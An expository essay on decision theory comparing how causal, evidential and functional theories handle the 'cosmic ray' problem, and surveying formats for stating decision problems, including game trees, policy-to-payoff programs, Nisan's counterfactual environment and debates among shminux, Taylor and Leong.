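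Everitt and colleagues show that CDT's answer can also depend on where the modeller puts the uncertainty. In their format, a hidden state can influence both the agent's action and what happens next, and further chance events can follow the action. They require every action to have a positive probability in each hidden state. The decision and the ray together determine the action, so the state can't include both, but it can include the ray alone. CDT then values the $100 at $99 and the $1 at nothing when ε is 0.001.

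Suppose the modeller treats the strike as a chance event that follows the act, and keeps every observed frequency the same. If q is also 0.001, a strike follows in half the cases where the agent takes the $100. EDT uses only the probabilities of outcomes given acts, so its values are still −$400 and $1. CDT now gets the same values and recommends the $1. The modeller's mistake here is making the act a cause of the strike. Everitt and colleagues say that in less obvious cases the modeller has to decide what belongs in the hidden state, and that they know of no general principle for doing so.

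A game tree gives the order of events and shows which situations the agent can't tell apart. In a tree for the cosmic ray problem, the agent moves, chance determines whether a ray strikes, and the payoffs follow. Her move has to be the decision rather than the act, because the act would come after the ray, when she could pick either sum and the ray would reverse nothing.

Trees are more useful when the agent chooses several times. Everitt and colleagues draw one for a problem about a parasite that attracts its hosts to cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. Petting the kitten is pleasant but is a sign of infection, so both of their evidential agents refuse to pet it. One agent treats only its next action as evidence, and it pays for the doctor. The other conditions on its whole policy, so it counts its future refusal as a sign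 of good health and doesn't pay. The tree is the same for both agents, so the person stating the problem also has to say whether later choices count as evidence.

An author can instead write a program that takes the agent's policy as input and returns her payoff. For the cosmic ray problem, the input would be $1 or $100, and the program would swap it for the other sum with probability ε and subtract $1,000 whenever it swapped. The average payoffs for the two inputs are the values we found by rating the decision. The three theories give the same answer here, because the author has already made the policy the option and assumed that changing it doesn't affect the ray. The program also has no parameter for q, so it can't represent the version of the problem that traps Eve.

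Soares and Fallenstein consider a more ambitious format, in which the environment's program contains the agent's program. The agent searches for proofs that if its program outputs a certain policy, a certain outcome follows. Nobody has to mark where the agent is, because the proof must establish that. But a false assumption can make an option look better than it is, as in the 5-and-10 problem. If the program always outputs "Low", and the policies Low, Medium and High are worth 1, 2 and 3, the method may pick Medium. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. The method also has trouble with chance events, such as cosmic rays.

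### An environment that determines the agent's beliefs

An author who uses a joint distribution has to supply q but needn't explain where it comes from. *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, by the forum writer Nisan, includes a rule for where q comes from. For every action, the agent reports a probability distribution over what would happen if it took that action. The environment then chooses the action, usually the one with the highest expected utility according to these reports, but occasionally an exploratory one.

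The agent also receives a prior that correctly describes its own behaviour. Since its behaviour can depend on the prior, Nisan looks for a fixed point, which is a prior that leads to the behaviour it describes. To succeed, an agent has to earn high utility at every fixed point and accurately report the action it takes.

To put the cosmic ray problem in this form, an author has to say how often the environment explores and whether "action" means Eve's decision or her act. If it means her act, and exploration makes her decide on the $100 less than about nine times as often as rays strike, there is a fixed point at which she usually takes the $1. Her report about the $1 is accurate there, but she earns little, so she fails Nisan's test even though she does well at another fixed point. If "action" means her decision, only the profitable fixed point remains.

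Zero probabilities remain a problem in this environment. Before reporting, the agent makes an observation from which it can infer whether exploration will occur. If it ignores the observation, it can evaluate each action by conditioning, but it wastes information. If it uses the observation and learns that exploration won't occur, some actions have probability zero and it can't condition on them.

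### Whether any format is neutral

In *Decisions are not about changing the world*, shminux argues that once a decision problem is completely described, solving it takes only arithmetic, and we don't need to reason about the agent's own reasoning. Listing the possible worlds gives the right answer in the cosmic ray problem.

But a list of worlds doesn't determine how to group them. Eve and shminux can agree on the four combinations of decision and strike and on the probability of each, do the arithmetic correctly, and still value the $100 differently. shminux groups the combinations by what the agent attempts, and values the $100 at $98.90. Eve groups them by what the agent ends up with, and values it at −$400 if q and ε are both 0.001.

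The probabilities can also depend on a disputed assumption. In the smoking lesion problem, shminux finds that smoking has the higher expected utility, and holds that it doesn't matter whether the lesion or the desire to smoke causes the cancer. A commenter noticed that shminux's probabilities didn't add up to 1, suggested including the probability of the lesion, and thought the core of the problem was that this probability doesn't depend on smoking. An evidentialist would reject that assumption. If people who smoke are more likely to have the lesion, the worlds with cancer get more weight when the agent evaluates smoking, and refraining can have the higher expected utility. Calculating expected utility can't settle this disagreement, because the probability of the lesion given each choice is an input to the calculation.

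Jessica Taylor raised a similar objection in reply to shminux. Taylor wrote that there is no difficulty if the problem is given as a function from the agent's policy to outcomes, but that real situations often aren't given that way. Someone then has to construct one world where the agent is the type of person who takes one box in Newcomb's problem and another where she is the type who takes two. shminux answered that both worlds are possible until the agent learns which she lives in. Taylor didn't rule out solving the problems this way, but said nobody had yet formally specified how to list the worlds.

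In Taylor's example, two players each pick 0 or 1. Picking 1 costs a player 1 unit and gives the other player 9 or 10. If each player lists the possible worlds by simulating the other, neither simulation ever finishes. shminux replied that we can list the four combinations of choices without simulating anyone, and assign probabilities as we learn more about the players. This is enough for a spectator, but a player also needs to know how the other's choice is related to her own. shminux denied proposing a decision theory, and Taylor concluded that they were interested in different problems.

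Chris Leong asks in *Counterfactuals* (2019) which links we can cut while still describing the same problem. Leong compares versions of Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion in which the correlations are perfect. In both, one option brings a small gain but always comes with a big loss. We usually imagine that the prediction changes too when we imagine a one-boxer taking both boxes, but we don't imagine that a non-smoker has the lesion when we imagine her smoking.

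Leong's explanation is partly physical. A brain and its decisions are so tightly coupled that separating them would require something new, such as a chip that makes the final decision, and that hardly seems like the same problem. But Leong supposes that the lesion acts on the brain through hormones, and we can easily imagine that these never arrive. The rest is convention. We expect a brain to make decisions and a predictor to predict them, so cutting either link seems to break the problem. But the lesion causes both smoking and cancer, so it still has a role if we remove one of these effects.

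By this test, we can separate the decision from the act in the cosmic ray problem without changing which problem it is, because the ray already has the same function as Leong's chip. The ray both reverses the decision and leads to the bill. When Carl sets his act to $100, he removes the reversal but keeps the bill, so he is arguably still considering the same problem. Someone could disagree if they think a cosmic ray in this story must reverse a choice, and on Leong's account that is partly a matter of convention.

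Some of the dispute concerns where to record an assumption. Stern describes a version of CDT that uses EDT's formula but treats interventions, which are outside causes that fix the act, as the options. Conditioning on these interventions in the cosmic ray problem gives Carl's values of $99 and $0. Schwarz similarly suggests that an agent using FDT could suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain option, which is an ordinary possibility, rather than suppose that a mathematical function has a different output. If being that kind of agent is independent of the ray, this gives the same values as rating the decision. An author can therefore choose between the theories by specifying the options.

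Stern cites the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock's proposal that we use causal models to state explicitly what we assume about a problem's causal structure and what question we are asking. For the cosmic ray problem, this means saying whether the decision affects the chance of a strike, and whether we are asking which sum to decide on or which sum to end up with.
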